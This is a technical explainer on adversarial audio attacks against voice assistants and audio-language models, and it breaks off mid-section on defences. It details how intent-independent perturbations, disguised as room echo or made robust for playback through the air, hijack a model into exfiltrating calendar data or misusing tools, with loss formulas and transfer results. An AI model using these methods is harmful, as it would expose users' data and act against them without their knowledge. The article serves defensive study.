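# Layered defences against adversarial audio attacks on speech-based AI systems

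## How speech-based AI systems turn sound into action

Adversarial audio is sound that an attacker has altered to make a speech-based AI system do what the attacker wants, while a human listener notices little or nothing. Most earlier research targeted speech recognisers, which turn speech into text, and sound classifiers, where the damage was a wrong transcript or label. Voice assistants can now search the web, read a calendar and send email, so the same kind of manipulation can make them act in the user's name. A layered defence places separate protections at several points between the microphone and that action, in the hope that an attack that gets past one will fail at another. The system's design determines where these protections can be placed.

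### From waveform to tool call

Suppose a user uploads a recording of a work meeting, with music playing quietly behind the voices, and asks an assistant for a summary. The assistant has access to the user's calendar and email.

The recording reaches the system as a waveform, a series of numbers that give the air pressure at successive instants. It may come from a file, as here, or live from a microphone or a call. The sample code in OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), a guide for developers, uses 24,000 numbers per second and treats 800 milliseconds of silence as the end of a speaker's turn. The waveform keeps nearly everything a listener would notice, including the words, the voices, the music and the echo of the room.

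A speech recogniser then transcribes the words, with some mistakes, but leaves out tone of voice, music and echo. A language model reads the transcript together with the user's request and the developer's standing instructions, and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Sometimes the answer includes a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, gave the tool-using models in their tests four functions: searching the web, downloading a file, listing the calendar and sending an email. The model only writes the call, which consists of a function's name and its arguments, such as a recipient and a message. Ordinary application code then runs the function. The call doesn't record which part of the input led to it,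 so at this stage a request to send an email looks the same whether the user wanted it or an attacker caused it.

### With and without a transcript

A cascaded system keeps these stages apart: a speech recogniser produces a transcript, and a separate language model receives only that transcript. The survey *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025) identifies ease of implementation as the main advantage of this design. Its drawbacks, according to the survey, are that the recogniser's mistakes carry into every later stage and each extra step adds delay. OpenAI's guide to choosing an architecture, *Voice agents*, recommends the cascade to developers who want control, because they can store the transcript and run policy checks on it before the language model responds.

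An audio-language model takes in sound directly. First, a network called an encoder turns each short stretch of waveform into a list of numbers called features. Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways of passing these features to the language model.

With discrete tokens, the system compares each feature vector $e_t$ with a fixed codebook of vectors $c_1, \dots, c_K$ and keeps only the number of the nearest entry:

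$$z_t = \arg\min_k \lVert e_t - c_k \rVert$$

The language model treats these numbers as additional words in its vocabulary. SpeechGPT has 1,000 audio tokens, and GLM-4-Voice has more than 16,300. The rounding removes any difference between sounds that share an entry, so a small change to the waveform has no effect until it pushes the features closer to a different entry.

Continuous features are not rounded, so fine acoustic detail reaches the language model, including any that an attacker has added. A small network, the adapter, converts the features into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini work this way, while Kimi-Audio feeds the language model both continuous features and discrete tokens. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) reports better results for continuous features on ordinary tasks in most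 cases, and steadier recognition of noisy recordings, though discrete tokens did better at identifying phonemes, the basic sounds of a language.

It is open to doubt how much current models gain from the extra detail. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defined the "acoustic surplus" of a task as the information that the audio $A$ carries about the right answer $Y$ beyond what the transcript $T$ carries:

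$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

The surplus is near zero for sorting news stories by topic but should be large for recognising a speaker's emotion. Billa then compared audio-language models with cascaded systems built around the same language model. On news topics, Ultravox gave almost the same answers as its cascaded counterpart, including the same mistakes (an agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Qwen2-Audio diverged more from its counterpart.

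Billa found text forming inside both models. Erasing the internal directions that predict words reduced accuracy to almost nothing, whereas erasing an equal number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics by four percentage points. Loudness and pitch were still partly readable in the last layers, but erasing them lowered Ultravox's accuracy on emotion by only about three points. Billa tested no attacks, and an attacker may still be able to exploit a signal that a model hardly uses on natural speech.

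Text decoded from inside the model is also a poor substitute for a transcript. When Billa decoded Ultravox's last layer into words, only about a third of them occurred in what the speaker had said. A second copy of the same language model could use these words to sort news stories, but it could not reliably tell whether a sentence was positive or negative. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, compared with 84% for Ultravox itself.

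A developer can instead run a speech recogniser alongside the audio-language model, and OpenAI's Realtime API, its interface for live voice models, offers this as an option. The transcript shows the recogniser's interpretation of the sound, which may differ from the voice model's. OpenAI tells developers to treat the transcript as "a rough guide", and it may arrive after the response. In an example from OpenAI, the recogniser wrote "I had otoo accident" while the voice model replied, correctly, about an auto accident. Users in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Live API*, report the same kind of mismatch with Google's voice model.

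In these cases the model was right and the transcript was wrong. Adversarial audio can cause the more dangerous reverse, where the transcript looks clean but the model follows something else, because a change designed to mislead one model may not affect another. OpenAI's remedy for ordinary mismatches is to have the voice model write the transcript in a second request, which costs three to five times as much as a separate recogniser if it processes only the latest turn. The two then agree more often, but the transcript is no longer an independent check, because the same model processes the same altered sound both times.

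A third arrangement separates listening from acting. GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI released to developers on 10 September 2026, listens and speaks at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, it can hand deeper reasoning and actions to other models and tools. The developer's application still checks permissions and obtains confirmations. In one of the two modes, however, the backend gets its account of the conversation from GPT-Live, so a listening error can still affect what the backend does.

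### Small changes with large effects

In its basic form, adversarial audio is a sum. The attacker takes a harmless recording $x$, the carrier, and adds a perturbation $\delta$ whose size stays under a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_p < \varepsilon$$

The subscript $p$ specifies how the perturbation's size is measured. With $p = \infty$, no number in the waveform may change by more than $\varepsilon$; with $p = 2$, the limit applies to the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and so to the perturbation's total energy. Within the limit, the attacker minimises a loss $L(M(x', c), r)$ to find the $\delta$ that makes a chosen response $r$ as likely as possible. Here $M$ is the model and $c$ is the rest of its input, including the user's request. Some attacks reshape the carrier with an artificial echo instead of adding noise, and $\delta$ is then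 the difference between the altered and original recordings.

A simplified example shows why a faint $\delta$ can be enough. Fifteen seconds of sound at 24,000 numbers per second make 360,000 numbers. Suppose the model's score for some response is a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight equal to plus or minus 0.01, and the perturbation raises or lowers each number by 0.001. If the attacker matches the sign of every change to the sign of its weight, the effects add up and the score rises by 360,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 3.6. If the signs are random, as in ordinary hiss, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by 0.006, so the attacker's perturbation has 600 times the effect of equally strong noise.

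Real models respond to small changes in their input roughly as a weighted sum would, and an attacker who can read a model's parameters can compute the signs of the weights in that approximation. Human listeners lack this sensitivity, at least to the same changes. Loud sounds mask quiet ones close to them in pitch and time, and people are used to ignoring the echo of a room. Training teaches a model to answer well on natural recordings, but does not guarantee that its answer will stay the same when an attacker picks the worst possible small change.

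### Who attacks, and with what knowledge

In an audio jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get a forbidden answer through speech or sound. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these attacks by where they intervene: the wording, the manner of speaking (such as accent or emotion), the waveform, or the model's internal representations. A jailbreaker controls the whole input and has little reason to hide anything from a listener.

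In auditory prompt injection, a third party alters audio that the user then gives to the system, so that the system follows the attacker instead of the user. Chen and colleagues mention online videos, audio that an agent collects from web pages, and calls in which one participant plays the altered sound. The attacker controls only that audio and usually cannot know what the user will ask. The signal therefore has to be intent-independent, meaning that the attacker makes it once and it works whatever the user says. It must also escape the user's notice. A filter for forbidden content may not catch the attack, because an action such as emailing next week's appointments breaks no content rule.

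Attackers also differ in what they know about the target. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Many real cases fall in between, because companies publish models closely related to those behind their commercial services, and an attacker can prepare a signal on the published model and try it on the commercial one. An attacker with either kind of access may also know about the defence. An adaptive attack is designed to get past a particular defence, so it tests that defence harder than attacks made without knowledge of it.

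How the sound reaches the system also affects whether an attack works. An uploaded file preserves the attacker's sample values almost exactly, apart from any compression. When the sound is played through a loudspeaker, the speaker, the room and the microphone all alter it, and other sounds mix with it. The perturbation must still work after these changes, so attackers can simulate them while searching for $\delta$.

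### Measuring attacks and defences

Suppose a test uses 100 altered recordings and 900 harmless ones. Without a defence, the assistant does what the attacker wanted on 80 of the altered recordings. A detector flags 90 of the altered recordings and 45 of the harmless ones.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
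| True positive rate, or recall | Share of attacks that the detector flags | 90 / 100 = 0.90 |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless inputs that the detector flags | 45 / 900 = 0.05 |
| Precision | Share of flagged inputs that are attacks | 90 / 135 = 0.67 |

Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. If only one recording in a thousand is altered, the same detector catches 90 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 recordings but also raises 4,995 false alarms, so its precision falls below 2%.

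Most detectors produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which to raise an alarm. Two measures, the area under the curve and the equal error rate, describe a detector without fixing a threshold in advance. Suppose a detector gives three attack recordings scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input. In this example, the attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the area is 0.89; guessing would give 0.5. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks missed equals the share of harmless inputs flagged. A threshold of 0.5 misses one attack in three and flags one harmless recording in three, so the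 equal error rate is 0.33.

Of these measures, attack success rate varies the most in meaning. Feng and colleagues average a judge's yes-or-no verdicts on whether each response was unsafe. For tool calls, Chen and colleagues multiply the share of trials that produce a call by the share of those calls with correct syntax and by the share of these that run with the right function and arguments. Shares of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9 would give a success rate of 0.81. The rate also depends on the number of tries. Some of the attacks that Feng and colleagues tested count as successful if any one of several variants works, and an attack with a 5% chance per try would succeed at least once in twenty independent tries 64% of the time. For defences, Feng and colleagues also report the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a system turns down. Their ten models refused 17% of such requests on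 average before anyone added a defence.

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power $P$ of the sound with that of the perturbation, in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{perturbation})}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, the perturbation has a tenth of the sound's power, and at 30 decibels it has a thousandth. Chen and colleagues measured about 30 decibels for altered music, but they compared it with music that already had a natural echo applied, so the figure doesn't count the echo as part of the perturbation. A high ratio does not mean a perturbation is harmless. When Billa mixed in babble as loud as the speech itself, a ratio of 0 decibels, the audio-language models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 percentage points on two tasks, much less damage than a designed signal can do at a thousandth of the power.

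### The altered meeting recording

Suppose the music behind the meeting is the carrier for an attack. A third party who handled the file before the user received it has added a perturbation to the music and left the voices unchanged. The attacker has white-box knowledge of a published model related to the one in the assistant, but does not know whether the user will ask for a summary, a translation or a list of decisions. Because the sound arrives as a file, room acoustics do not distort the perturbation. The attacker wants the assistant to list the user's appointments and email them to an outside address. The summary that the user asked for requires neither the calendar nor an email.

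## Attacks that work whatever the user says

The model's answer depends on the user's request as well as the recording, so a perturbation that makes the model produce an email after one request may do nothing after another. An intent-independent signal, which is meant to work whatever the user asks, has to outweigh almost any request. Researchers first developed perturbations that work across different recordings, and later ones that also work across different user instructions.

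### From spoilt transcripts to planted instructions

Early attacks on speech recognisers required a new perturbation for every recording, which took too long to compute while someone was speaking. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) looked for one perturbation that would spoil the transcript of any speech. They attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser from Mozilla, with full knowledge of its parameters.

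A few wrong letters are of no use to an attacker, so they set a minimum amount of damage. The character error rate (CER) counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one transcript into another, and divides them by the length of the original. Misspelling "test sentence" as "test sentense" gives 1/13, or about 0.08. Neekhara and colleagues counted a success only above 0.5. If $C(x)$ is the transcript of a recording $x$, the aim is a perturbation $\delta$, under a fixed size limit, for which

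$$\Pr_{x}\big[\,\mathrm{CER}(C(x),\, C(x+\delta)) > 0.5\,\big] \ge \rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of all speech recordings that the attacker wants to spoil.

Their algorithm went through 5,000 recordings one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed on a recording, it computed a small addition that spoiled that transcript too, added it, and clipped the total back to the size limit. The finished perturbation spoiled 89% of transcripts of recordings outside this set. Its peak was on average 32 decibels below that of the speech, roughly the gap between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Random noise of the same size did much less damage. DeepSpeech evidently had weaknesses that could be exploited on most speech, so an attacker who had found them once did not need to search again. The same perturbation spoiled 42% of the transcripts of a second recogniser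 with a different architecture, and 63% at a level 2.5 decibels higher.

In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) note that perturbations of this kind typically had to line up precisely with the speech, which is hard to arrange when someone is talking live. Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed that requirement with a method called AdvPulse. Its signal lasts less than a second, works from any point in the audio stream and makes the target model give a result the attacker chooses.

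Language models let attackers control a system's replies, which are more valuable to them than a transcript or a label. In 2023 Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues altered sounds so that a multimodal model would include the attacker's instruction in its reply. A chat model's input includes its earlier replies, so the planted instruction could steer later turns. Chen and colleagues, who knew of no other earlier work on auditory prompt injection, point out that the 2023 work consisted of case studies on two models, with perturbations that a listener could hear.

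Ma and colleagues tested how far one signal can override different written instructions. They computed a short sound that an attacker places before any speech, and tried it on two audio-language models, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech. One version silences the model by making the end-of-answer token the most likely first token. With a sound of about three seconds, Qwen2-Audio produced nothing for 99.9% of the test recordings.

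During the search, the model was instructed to transcribe English speech. The finished segment still silenced it on 99.7% of the recordings when it was told to translate into French, and on 97% when it was told to identify the speaker's gender. Changing the spoken language weakened the attack more. On German recordings, the rate fell to 74% for transcription and 59% for translation.

Another version redirected the model to a different task. Asked for a French translation, Qwen2-Audio wrote an English transcript instead, nearly as accurate as one the user had requested (6.3% of words wrong, compared with 5.2%). The segment also overrode a request for a Chinese translation, a task that was not used in training. But when the user asked for the speaker's gender, the model still answered, and was right about 90% of the time. There the segment mainly changed the language of the reply, which was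 usually English even when the user had asked for French. A variant that Ma and colleagues trained on human transcripts, instead of the model's own, interfered more and often produced a transcript in place of the answer. A signal described as "universal" may therefore work well on requests that resemble the attacker's training examples and only partly on others.

Ma and colleagues also made segments whose effect depends on the speaker. One silenced 92% of recordings of women and 15% of recordings of men. A developer who tested a system mainly with male voices could easily overlook such a segment.

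### How AudioHijack overrides a request

AudioHijack, the white-box method that Chen and colleagues developed, gives the attacker control over the model's answer and also disguises the sound.

Chen and colleagues search for a perturbation of the recording that makes the model begin its answer with words the attacker chose. A more obvious approach is to mix a quiet spoken command into the recording, but the user might hear it, and some audio-language models do not follow spoken commands. Making the sound's features resemble those of a written command also works poorly, because models represent sound and text in different regions of their feature space.

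This works because a language model computes each token from everything before it, including its own earlier output. Once an answer begins with agreement to an action, the action becomes a likely continuation, much as if the user had asked for it. The attacker therefore only has to control the opening, and the audio doesn't need to contain a command that a person could make out.

For one known request $c$, the attacker could minimise the loss $L(M(x', c), r)$, where $r$ is now the chosen opening. The real request is unknown, so Chen and colleagues collect a set $\hat{C}$ of sample requests and minimise the expected loss, which is the average over that set:

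$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \hat{C}}\big[\,L(M(x', c),\, r)\,\big]$$

Suppose the attacker is choosing between two signals, A and B, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model writes $r$:

| Request | Loss with A | Probability of $r$ with A | Loss with B | Probability of $r$ with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |
| Translation | 3.0 | 5% | 0.6 | 55% |
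| List of decisions | 3.5 | 3% | 0.4 | 67% |
| Average loss | 2.2 | | 0.5 | |

An attacker who prepares only for the summary request picks A, which is nearly useless if the user asks for anything else. Averaging over the sample requests favours B. A signal that exploits a quirk in how the model handles the word "summarise" does badly on the other requests, so the search moves towards effects that all the sample requests share. These effects are more likely to carry over to a request the attacker did not foresee.

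To find such a signal, the attacker computes whether raising or lowering each number in the waveform would reduce the loss. The rounding in models with discrete tokens blocks this calculation, because most tiny changes leave the loss the same. Chen and colleagues compute the direction of each change as if the model blended codebook entries in proportion to their closeness, so that a tiny change shifts the proportions slightly. The model still receives ordinary rounded tokens during the search, so the finished signal works on the real system. Rounding alone therefore does not guarantee safety against an attacker who knows the codebook.

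Chen and colleagues also examined why some signals failed on new requests. When a language model writes a token, it assigns an attention weight to every earlier token, and these weights determine how much each one contributes. In successful attacks the altered audio received more of the weight. In failed ones the user's request drew it away. They therefore added a second term to the loss:

$$\max(\kappa - W,\, 0)$$

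Here $W$ is the attention from the tokens of the attacker's chosen opening to the altered audio, averaged over the model's layers, and $\kappa$ is the minimum the search aims for. The search raises $W$ when it is below $\kappa$; otherwise the term is zero.

Chen and colleagues compared the effects of the two ideas on Voxtral-Mini. Signals computed for a single request succeeded on only 18% to 65% of unseen requests, depending on the misbehaviour, while signals computed over many requests stayed above 77%. The attention term raised the success rate of single-request signals by 11 to 33 percentage points, but added only 1 to 14 points when the search already covered many requests. Variety in the sample requests therefore matters more than the attention term. Attention to the altered audio also rose during searches without the term, which suggests that such signals generally work in part by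 drawing the model's attention away from the user. A defender can try to measure this shift inside the model.

### The disguise as an echo

A signal that must override many different requests usually has to be stronger than one built for a single request, and so is easier to hear. Chen and colleagues hide it in room echo, which listeners already expect in recordings.

In a room, a sound reaches the listener directly and then again, more faintly, from the walls. Each number in the resulting waveform is a weighted sum of the current and earlier numbers of the original:

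$$x'_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} h_k\, x_{t-k}$$

If $h_0 = 1$, $h_{2400} = 0.3$ and all other weights are zero, then at 24,000 numbers per second the listener hears the sound and then one fainter repeat a tenth of a second later. A real room produces many such repeats close together, and the full list of weights is called the room's impulse response.

AudioHijack starts from the impulse response of a real room and adjusts its weights separately for each short stretch of the carrier. A penalty keeps the result close to what the natural echo would produce, and a final step restores the original loudness. Because the perturbation consists of delayed copies of the carrier, it rises and falls with the carrier and lies at the same frequencies. A perturbation that the attacker simply adds to the waveform tends to sound like electronic noise.

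For speech, the signal-to-noise ratio was 29 decibels, compared with 22 for the better of two methods that add a perturbation directly. As with the music figure, the reference already had a natural echo, which makes the result look better than it is. A program that estimates how listeners would rate speech quality gave the altered speech a score of 3.2, against 2.2 for the same rival method.

The paper's experiments involved no human subjects, so the word "imperceptible" in its title rests on computed similarity to ordinary reverberant sound. A user who knew the original recording might well notice that it now sounded as if it came from a different room. But the attacker only needs the user not to become suspicious, and a user who has only the altered version would have little reason to suspect an echo.

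CyberInsider's phrase "nearly imperceptible" is closer to the evidence than the claim in several press reports that nobody can hear the sound. Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* describes the audio as "completely undetectable to the human ear", and OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, calls it "inaudible". La Nación's *Así funciona AudioHijack, capaz de tomar el control de tu IA* attributes the attack to frequencies that people cannot perceive, but also compares the effect to a natural echo.

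AudioHijack's changes lie in the same frequency range as the speech or music that carries them, not in the ultrasonic range as the reports said. A waveform with 24,000 numbers per second can represent frequencies only up to half that number, 12,000 hertz, and people with good hearing perceive sounds up to about 20,000 hertz. A developer who believed the reports might install a filter against ultrasound, which would leave the signal untouched.

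### Results on thirteen models

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 published audio-language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Three use discrete tokens, nine use continuous features, and one uses both. For each setting, they computed a signal using 100 sample requests and tested it on 100 others, some written and some spoken.

Chen and colleagues tried to make the model misbehave in six ways: claim that it could not hear the recording, refuse an ordinary request, state something false, give the user a malicious link, take on a different persona or misuse a tool. Three other language models judged whether the response showed the intended behaviour, except in the tool tests, where the researchers checked the calls themselves.

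The success rates for the five kinds that involve no tools averaged between 0.84 and 0.94 across the models. Getting a model to say the attacker's words was slightly easier than getting the full behaviour. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, for example, sometimes repeated a false claim and then corrected it in the next sentences. The length of the request made little difference, though success rates fell slightly beyond 100 tokens. Results varied more for spoken requests than for written ones.

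Only three of the models can use tools, so the tool results cover fewer models. Both ends of the headline range come from these three. Web searches succeeded most often, at 96%, and the two-step task in the meeting example, listing the appointments and then emailing them, succeeded least often, at 79%. The two-step task succeeded in 95% of trials on Ultravox, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user for confirmation before sending anything.

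For file downloads, the attack also succeeded more often when the attacker's chosen opening was the tool call itself (an average success rate of 0.93) than when it was a sentence announcing the download (0.84). Chen and colleagues suspect that training has made these models too likely to produce structured output. If they are right, the training that makes tool use reliable also helps attackers.

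Attacks on SpeechGPT succeeded at rates of only 0.15 to 0.42, whereas the other models averaged at least 0.90 for the misbehaviours without tools. Chen and colleagues point to SpeechGPT's small vocabulary of audio tokens, which gives the attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from and less fine control over the sound. This explanation is plausible, but SpeechGPT also differs from the other models in other ways, and Chen and colleagues did not vary the vocabulary alone. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio also use discrete tokens, with much larger vocabularies, and were about as vulnerable as the models with continuous features.

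In further tests on single models, cutting the number of sample requests from 100 to 20 still left attack success rates of at least 0.64 on Voxtral-Mini, so an attacker does not need a large collection of requests. Halving the length of the carrier had a similar effect, with a minimum success rate of 0.63. More randomness in the model's word choice reduced tool misuse faster than other kinds of attack, because a tool call with a single wrong symbol may not run.

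The attack succeeds less often when the altered audio makes up a smaller share of the recording. On Gemma-3n, the smallest of the models, Chen and colleagues altered a fixed 15 seconds and placed it within longer and longer clips. The success rate fell from 0.97 in a one-minute clip to 0.58 in a ten-minute clip, and recovered to 0.89 when they doubled the altered portion. The attack tried to make the model claim that it could not hear the audio, which is one of the simpler misbehaviours. Their hardware did not allow longer clips, so an attack that triggers a tool call from a recording of an hour-long meeting remains untested.

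Preparing a signal takes little time. Chen told IEEE Spectrum, as Futurism reports, that training takes about half an hour. Measured times on two graphics processors ranged from 32 minutes for a one-minute clip to 107 minutes for a ten-minute one. The attacker has to train the signal only once, however many users of the model the recording reaches.

The evidence that these attacks work whatever the user says is limited. Chen and colleagues drew their training and test requests from the same two collections, which consist mainly of questions about a recording and ordinary spoken queries, so the test requests were new but similar in kind to those used to train the signal. An attack can lose part of its effect when the request is less similar, as the gender question in the experiments of Ma and colleagues shows. This limit offers little protection in the meeting example, because an attacker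 would expect requests for summaries and translations.

### From published models to commercial services

Chen and colleagues computed signals on published models and sent them to three commercial models from Microsoft and Mistral through the companies' APIs. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral Mini have close published relatives. Voxtral Small was a harder target because, although it shares its audio encoder with the published Voxtral-Mini, it has a different and much larger language model, with 24 billion parameters.

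| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims not to hear the audio | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Refuses an ordinary request | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| States something false | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Gives a malicious link | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Takes on a persona | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Misuses a tool | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

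For each kind of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues sent 50 trials that had already succeeded on the published model. The figures therefore measure how often an attack that works on the published model also works on the target system. An attacker who sent untested signals would succeed less often, but attackers can test on the published model first, so the selection is realistic for attacks prepared this way.

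Voxtral Small shares an encoder with the model the attack was built on but has a different language model. The shared encoder was enough for a general change of behaviour to transfer in about half the trials, but an exact web address rarely did. Tool misuse succeeded in 41% of trials, even though the attacker did not know how the commercial services present tools to their models.

The attack is much weaker against models that are not close relatives of the one it was built on. Chen and colleagues name insufficient transfer between model families as a main limitation, along with the need to read a model's parameters. La Nación mentions Gemini, ChatGPT and Siri as chatbots that could receive the hidden commands, but the experiments included none of them. A voice model is much harder to attack this way if its company has never published a close relative of it or any of its main components. Secrecy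 does not remove the weakness, however, and Chen and colleagues suggest that future attackers might adjust their signals using only the model's responses.

The commercial tests also covered only the models. The researchers defined the tools themselves and did not attack a finished product on a phone or a smart speaker. In a reply to IEEE Spectrum, quoted by Futurism, Microsoft noted that the tests used "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself" and that developers can add further layers of protection in their applications. That is a fair description of the experiment, but it leaves the protection to developers, and the tests did not measure how many of them have added any.

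### Sound played through a room

In all the experiments in their paper, Chen and colleagues gave the models digital audio. AI-Radar's *Voice AI Systems Under Attack* reports that the team also injected a signal into a live voice chat, but this would go beyond those experiments, and the paper lists tests on real devices as future work.

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, tested an over-the-air attack on Qwen2-Audio. They computed noise that makes the model write a chosen phrase, played it through a laptop's loudspeaker, recorded it with a phone and gave the recording to the model. The phrases included one that would wake an assistant and separate orders to delete calendar events and send money. The signals worked in every trial when given to the model as digital files.

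Sadasivan and colleagues computed a signal without accounting for the room, and it failed completely when played through the air. They then applied the same principle to the room that AudioHijack applies to requests. During the search, they randomly shifted the sound in time, added noise and removed some frequency bands, so that only a signal that survived such changes could succeed. Time shifts did not help, either alone or with added noise. Combining time shifts with the removal of frequency bands raised the success rate to 70%, and using all three changes raised it to 100%.

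Each of these percentages comes from ten trials. The trials differ in the random choices the model makes while writing its answer, not in room, distance or equipment. A rate of 100% therefore shows that an over-the-air attack is possible with this laptop and phone, but gives little indication of how often it would work under other conditions.

The targeted test was also easier than the meeting example because no user was speaking, so the signal had no competing request to override. Sadasivan and colleagues changed the developer's standing instructions to tell the model to ignore background noise, and the wake phrase still appeared every time. But they counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the phrase, and no assistant deleted an appointment or sent money. The researchers acknowledge that they did not model the wake-word detectors and password checks of real products.

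A second experiment did include speech, though it aimed only to make the model less useful. Here the noise pushes the encoder's features as far as possible from those of the clean recording:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x) \rVert_2$$

where $F$ is the encoder. Sadasivan and colleagues computed one noise signal from 100 speech clips and added it digitally to 2,000 test clips. In the louder of two settings, the word error rate, which they measured against the model's transcript of the clean clip, was 55%, compared with 21% for random noise within the same limit. At a tenth of that amplitude the difference was much smaller, 28% against 21%.

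They then played the louder noise through the air together with 25 speech samples and measured the model's perplexity, which is 1 when the model assigns full probability to every word it writes and rises as those probabilities fall. The average was about 1 for clean speech, 3 with random noise and 14 with the adversarial noise. Telling the model to ignore background noise lowered the average for adversarial noise only to 12. The results varied widely between samples, but they show that one signal can disturb different utterances in a real room, much as Neekhara and colleagues had shown for audio files.

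The noise in the over-the-air tests could reach a tenth of the largest amplitude that the recording format allows. Many listeners would probably notice it, even if they took it for ordinary background sound, and it isn't disguised the way AudioHijack's signals are. Futurism's article opens with a podcast that takes over a listener's smart speaker while playing in the background. That attack would need a well-hidden signal that still works after passing through the loudspeaker and the room, overrides whatever the listener is saying and triggers a real tool. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Sadasivan and colleagues tested that combination, and the listener's room would add its own echo to any that an attacker had shaped for a file.

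## Defences on the sound itself

Playing an adversarial signal through the air can stop it from working, as Sadasivan and colleagues found with one that had not been prepared for the room. A defender can try to cause the same failure deliberately by processing each recording before it reaches the model.

The weighted-sum example shows why processing the sound can work. The perturbation raised the model's score by 3.6 because the sign of every change matched the sign of its weight. If processing reverses a random quarter of those signs, the rise halves to 1.8, and if it makes all the signs random, the rise almost disappears. Processing affects the recognition of ordinary speech much less, because models are trained on recordings that already differ in noise, microphone and compression.

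A defender can process the incoming sound and use the result for detection or purification. A detector compares the model's output on the original and processed sound and raises an alarm if they disagree. The detector leaves harmless recordings intact but flags some of them by mistake. Purification gives the model only the processed sound, so it raises no alarms, but it alters harmless recordings too. An attacker who knows how the sound is processed can try to defeat either defence by searching for a perturbation that still works after processing.

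### Comparing the sound before and after a distortion

The best-known detector of this kind dates from 2021 and protects speech recognisers. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribed each recording $x$ twice, once as it arrived and once after a distortion $g$. The detector raises an alarm if the character error rate between the two transcripts exceeds a threshold $t$:

$$\mathrm{CER}\big(C(x),\, C(g(x))\big) > t$$

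In one example, a harmless question about the weather has the same transcript before and after the audio is distorted. An altered version of the recording is transcribed as "browse to evil dot com" before the distortion and as the weather question, slightly misspelt, after it. The character error rate between the altered version's two transcripts is 0.72.

Hussain and colleagues tried five distortions:

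- **Quantisation** rounds each number in the waveform to one of 64 levels.
- **Resampling** reduces 16,000 numbers per second to 6,000 and fills the gaps by interpolation, which loses everything above 3,000 hertz.
- **Filtering** finds the recording's typical centre frequency and turns down sound above 1.5 times that frequency or below a tenth of it.
- **Linear predictive coding** describes each number as a weighted sum of the 20 before it plus a remainder, $x_n = \sum_{k=1}^{20} a_k x_{n-k} + e_n$. It keeps the weights $a_k$, which roughly capture the shape of the speaker's vocal tract, and replaces the remainder $e_n$ with random noise.
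- **Mel inversion** reduces the sound to its loudness in 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them, and estimates a new waveform from these values.

On 100 speech clips, the detector separated harmless recordings from three attacks that plant a chosen phrase, with areas under the curve of at least 0.93 and mostly 1.00. It did less well against the universal perturbation that Neekhara and colleagues had built two years earlier, with an area under the curve between 0.91 and 0.97 and 83% to 92% of recordings classified correctly. A universal perturbation garbles the transcript instead of replacing it with an unrelated phrase, so removing it changes the text less.

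The detector has little effect on normal use. The system can keep the transcript of the untouched recording, and the two transcriptions can run in parallel. The distortions took between 0.001 and 0.78 seconds per clip, compared with 2.5 seconds for DeepSpeech itself. However, the distortion must be strong enough to disrupt the perturbation without changing the transcripts of harmless speech.

These results assume an attacker who does not know about the detector. Hussain and colleagues then built an adaptive attack, in which the perturbation has to produce the attacker's phrase $\tau$ both with and without the distortion:

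$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell(x+\delta,\tau) + \ell(g(x+\delta),\tau), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty < \varepsilon$$

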